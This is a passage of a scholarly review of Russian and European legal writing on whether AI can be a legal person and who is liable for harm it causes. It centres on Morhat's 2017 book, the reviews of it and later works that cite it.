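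Rybin reports Klaus Heine's objection that slaves were real people with thoughts and feelings and could do far more than an AI system. Rybin answers that some systems now greatly exceed ordinary human skills. He still wants the reduced status to be permanent at the present level of technology, because he thinks strong AI is unlikely in the foreseeable future, and he cites John Searle's 1980 paper on minds and programs in support. Searle's argument was about whether a machine that runs a program understands anything, so it is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do, which matters more for liability.

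Rybin prefers to hold the manufacturer liable for harm, since manufacturers control the technology more than users do. But he would have the courts ask whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger. When even the developer cannot follow how a system works, the answer will often be no, and the victim would then go uncompensated, a problem that strict liability avoids.

*К вопросу о возможности признания искусственного интеллекта субъектом деликтных обязательств* (2020) opposes making AI liable for harm, chiefly because victims could lose out. Nikitenko repeats a warning that one robot might own another, which would leave nobody able to pay. The worry has some basis, since the Dentons bill of 2016 contemplated robot-agents in possession of other robots. Nikitenko still favours a new kind of legal person for AI, with rights that depend on what each system can do. He bases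 this on AI's ability to make its own decisions, which he treats as a legal form of will. Rybin answers arguments of this type well by pointing out that a person who depends entirely on a guardian remains a subject of law, so autonomy cannot be what makes someone a subject.

### Europe after the resolution

The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality.

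Parliament then dropped the idea of legal personality for AI systems too, calling it unnecessary in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI because the harm these systems cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It recommended strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, with compulsory insurance and compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. On the same day, it also rejected legal personality for AI in a resolution on intellectual property, partly out of concern for human creators.

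The Commission's own proposal, the AI liability directive of September 2022, was narrower. It would have left national rules on fault in place but helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let courts, in some cases, presume the link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. EU governments and Parliament never agreed on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and did so later that year.

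The surviving reform is the new product liability directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. When assessing whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it, provided the victim shows that it is likely. National laws must apply these rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so on 5 December the 1985 rules still applied. In the delivery robot case, the new rules would give the pedestrian a claim against the manufacturer only if the robot was defective. National law still determines whether the courier company must also pay.

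### Russian law on personality and liability

Russian law still treats AI as an object, as I. A. Filipova and V. D. Koroteev explain in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A robot is a thing, and probably an indivisible one, because separating its software from its body would destroy it or change its purpose. A virtual system has no special status, and the rules on computer programs cover it only imperfectly, since the statutory definition of AI also includes infrastructure and services. Filipova and Koroteev found no national legal system that treated AI systems as subjects. They propose adding AI to the Civil Code's list of objects and treating some systems, including virtual ones, as "electronic agents" with quasi-subject status.

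Liability for harm depends mainly on the ordinary rules that decide the pedestrian's case. Lawyers still disagree about whether those rules are enough. This is the central question of Andrei Bogustov's *Тенденции развития деликтного права и модельное законодательство СНГ об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which examines the model laws of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. Parliament has made one relevant change. Since 2025, companies testing new technology under Russia's experimental legal regimes, which suspend some ordinary rules, have had to insure their liability for harm, including harm from AI. The insured party is the company, so a victim can be paid without anyone deciding whether the robot is a person.

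## How Russian legal writers review and cite the book

The only known review of the 2017 book is by an engineer, Evdokimov, and appeared in 2018 in the law bulletin of Moscow City Pedagogical University. Evdokimov had a doctorate in technical sciences and a lower research degree in cultural studies, and belonged to the oil and gas section of the Russian Academy of Natural Sciences, a voluntary association separate from the state academy. The journal's record lists the review's title and his degrees but not his opinion of the book, which is therefore unknown. The journal's website files the review under "Pedagogy and Psychology", apparently by mistake.

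Morhat's work featured heavily in the bulletin that year. Issue 2 carried his own article on the definition of AI, issue 3 had Evdokimov's review, and issue 4 had Frolova's review of the bibliographic index. This may only be because few people in Russia were writing about AI and law.

### Grebennikov and Frolova on the works of 2018

The longest assessment of Morhat's work is Grebennikov's August 2018 review in the journal Lex Russica, which covers Morhat's two monographs from that year. The 2017 book appears only in a footnote to the review's strongest praise. Grebennikov writes that Morhat's 2017 and 2018 publications could together replace most of a bookshelf, and that they are the best work in Russian on AI and law. This praise covers the 2017 book and four other publications, but Grebennikov does not discuss the 2017 book's contents. By his own account, Morhat had no competing books.

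Grebennikov, who headed a department at RUDN University that studies the courts and law enforcement, noted that Morhat used few court cases. This gap is surprising because Morhat is a judge, but the complaint is a little unfair. Elena Fedoruk's 2024 dissertation, *Институт юридической ответственности в контексте развития технологий искусственного интеллекта*, picks out three landmark decisions on machines as authors or inventors, from China, South Africa and Australia, and all three came after 2018.

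He also asked why Morhat had left out a 2011 Nevada law on self-driving cars. The law defines AI as the use of computers and related equipment to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". The omission is small, but both monographs aimed to cover foreign material widely, and later writers found the provision useful. Fedoruk cites it, as does Agibalova in the article *Legal status of artificial intelligence and legal liability* (about 2020).

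Grebennikov called it a substantial shortcoming that Morhat offered no concrete proposals for legislation. In particular, he wanted to know whether the Civil Code should have rules on the legal personality of the "legal entity". He must have meant the electronic person, because the Code already has a chapter on legal entities.

Morhat's November 2018 article addresses the general complaint, since it contains draft clauses on ownership and a draft definition of AI for the federal law on information. Morhat writes that a statutory definition obviously has to differ from a scholar's, so he did not expect judges to work with his long list of abilities. On the particular question, his answer was to wait. This may have disappointed Grebennikov, who had concluded from the monographs that Russia needed new rules "yesterday". Nothing shows that Morhat wrote the article as a reply, and Russian law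 dissertations usually include proposed amendments anyway.

There is better evidence that he took up Grebennikov's point about non-living matter. The November definition describes AI as "not living in the biological sense of this concept", which in Russian is Grebennikov's exact phrase, including the unnecessary "of this concept". The European Parliament's 2017 resolution lacks those words, so Grebennikov is the likelier source.

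Frolova, whose department is named after Maltsev, reviewed only the bibliographic index and does not discuss the 2017 book. She calls Morhat a recognised specialist and recommends the index as a way to separate serious work from the many amateur articles. She criticises it for having no list of authors and for putting some entries in the wrong section, but treats both faults as minor. The missing list is a real nuisance, though, because a reader who wants everything by one author may have to look through all 31 sections.

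### Who cites Morhat, and for what

Twelve works by other writers, found by searching legal articles, dissertations and reports, serve as a sample of how people use Morhat. The sample excludes reviews, and it can show what writers take from him but not how often they cite him. The most recent writer in the sample to adopt the idea of the electronic person is Mikhail Kuznetsov, a student at a fire service university in St Petersburg, in *Электронное лицо как продукт искусственного интеллекта* (2024).

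| Writer | Work by Morhat | Pages | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasilev and colleagues, 2018 | 2017 book | 69 | Definition, weak and strong AI |
| Laptev, 2019 | 2017 book | 69, 132–141 | Definition, liability |
| Nikitenko, 2020 | 2017 book | 69 | Features of AI |
| Minbaleev and colleagues, after October 2019 | 2017 book | 39–40, 63–64, 68 | Definition |
| Minbaleev, 2022 | 2017 book | 39–40, 63–64, 68 | Definition |
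| Agibalova, about 2020 | Dissertation, 2018 article | 30, 68 | Definition, electronic person |
| Kovanov, 2024 | Abstract of dissertation | – | Definition |
| Dyakonova, 2024 | Dissertation | 41 | Definition |
| Fedoruk, 2024 | Dissertation, 2018 article | 65 (article) | Earlier research, electronic person |
| Kuznetsov, 2024 | 2018 article | 35 | Importance of the topic |
| Arkhiereev, 2025 | Dissertation | 30–31 | Definition |
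| Rybin, 2025 | 2019 article | – | Electronic person |

Nine of the twelve use Morhat for his account of what AI is, and three for the electronic person. None uses him mainly as a source on foreign law, although Grebennikov and Frolova praised his command of foreign literature. Perhaps writers who find a foreign source through Morhat cite it directly, without citing him.

Five of the works cite the 2017 book, all of them on the question of what AI is. Three cite page 69. No work in the sample cites anything after page 141 of the book's 257 pages.

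Morhat's later works seem to have displaced the book. Its latest citation with a known date is from 2022, and the known citations in all six works from 2024 and 2025 are to his dissertation, its abstract or his articles. This is probably partly because the dissertation is easier to find. Russian universities have to post dissertations online before the defence, while the book came from a small publisher and is hard to find. A doctoral dissertation also carries more academic weight, and Morhat's has a newer version of the definition.

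### How closely they read him

Laptev's citation is the most informative because it is the only known one that uses the book for more than the nature of AI. He cites pages 132–141 for three approaches to liability, which place it on the programmer, the person who uses the robot as a tool, or the intelligent robot itself. The book therefore discussed liability at some length. Laptev presents these as approaches found in the literature, so Morhat may have been surveying other people's views, and the citation does not show which approach Morhat preferred.

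Laptev doesn't mention Morhat again, but his own scheme seems to arrange the same options chronologically. For the next few decades, he treats the robot as an object and holds its possessor liable first and the manufacturer second. He insists that the possessor is not the same as the user, which implicitly corrects the second approach. From about the middle of the century, robots might be liable themselves, and their creators would pay only if the robot could not. Even then, a creator would not be liable for behaviour nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Laptev borrows this exception from criminal law, where the other accomplices are not liable for a crime one of them commits outside the common plan. In the twenty-second century, AI without a body might become a legal subject too.

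He consulted most of his online sources in June and July 2018, just as Morhat's two later monographs were coming out. That may be why he relied on the 2017 book for a question that the first of them covers.

Agibalova read Morhat less carefully. She takes the definition from the dissertation but stops at "abilities and capabilities", leaving out the list of what they are. The shortened version would fit almost any computer program with some autonomy. She and Fedoruk both cut Ponkin and Redkina's definition in a similar place. Fedoruk then gives it as an example of a definition that avoids the idea of autonomy, although the full version includes it.

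On liability, Agibalova sets out seven models, ranging from nobody being liable to the robot itself being liable. Under the last, she cites Morhat's view that a separate institution of the electronic person would bring order to the legislation. She replies that an AI system has no consciousness and cannot understand that it is committing an offence. This is a good reason not to prosecute a machine, but it doesn't answer Morhat's point, since companies have no consciousness either and civil law still treats them as legal persons. Her view was the majority one in a survey she reports from Kutafin University, where Morhat taught. In it, 75% of respondents thought it absurd to treat AI as a subject of law by analogy with companies, and only 3% found the idea promising.

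Fedoruk engages with the ideas more than anyone else in the sample. She calls Morhat's dissertation a thorough study with debatable but interesting conclusions, but asks whether the law needs any of the new "quasi-" and "pseudo-" subjects and "units". She is criticizing Morhat's terminology, though she does not name him there. She was also arguing against an idea associated with her own supervisor, Vladislav Arkhipov, who co-authored the Dentons bill on robot-agents.

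Her main argument is that lawyers confuse technical autonomy with legal autonomy. An automatic water bowl for a cat and a vending machine both work without supervision, but nobody wants to give them rights, and she sees a delivery robot that waits for the green light as no different. This is a fair objection to anyone who moves straight from "autonomous" to "subject of law", but it answers only half of what she cites from Morhat. He also pointed out that the law already extends legal personality to corporations, and in that discussion she does not explain why corporations qualify and robots cannot. She relies instead on the fact that AI stops working without electricity. This argument is weak, because a person on a ventilator also depends on a power supply and keeps every legal right.

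The two citations from 2025 are briefer. Arkhiereev engages with Morhat's wording and Rybin is interested in where the term "electronic person" came from, but neither needs the 2017 book for this.

Kuznetsov mentions Morhat only in passing, agreeing with him that rights in works made by AI are topical but little studied. Morhat wrote that in 2018, and it was no longer true by 2024, when Fedoruk's bibliography listed dozens of articles on AI and law. Kuznetsov then proposes an electronic person that could hold copyright and presents the definition of the term as his own. He doesn't mention that Morhat had already published a definition, which Grebennikov had called unique, or that Morhat saw no pressing need to let AI hold copyright.

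### Mixed-up titles and a word that spread

Some of the confusion between the works comes from Morhat himself. The Russian reference list in his November 2018 article includes the monograph on legal personality, at 113 pages. His English version of the list gives that entry the title of the intellectual property monograph but keeps the 113 pages. This error and the misplaced link in the entry for the 2017 book could easily lead a reader to cite the wrong work, a mix-up like Minbaleev's over the page count.

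Fedoruk refers to monographs that came out "on the basis of" the dissertation, without naming them. Morhat published all three of his known monographs before Grebennikov's review appeared, when he was still a candidate of law, though the dissertation research may well have come first. To a reader who starts from the dissertation, the 2017 book therefore looks like a by-product of it, although the book preceded it. Agibalova's references list Morhat's article on AI as an "electronic person" as one on AI as a "legal entity", which in English suggests that he wanted AI to have the legal status of a company.

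The word "unit" has spread more widely than the book. Fedoruk quotes a 2020 definition by Ildar Begishev and two co-authors in which AI takes material form in technical devices called units. This is close to Morhat's later usage, where the unit carries the AI. Kuznetsov also uses the word, but he explains it as the "basic units" of AI, as if they were components, whereas Morhat meant whole systems. Neither passage credits Morhat with the term. The writers may have picked it up from the titles of his 2018 works, where it is prominent.
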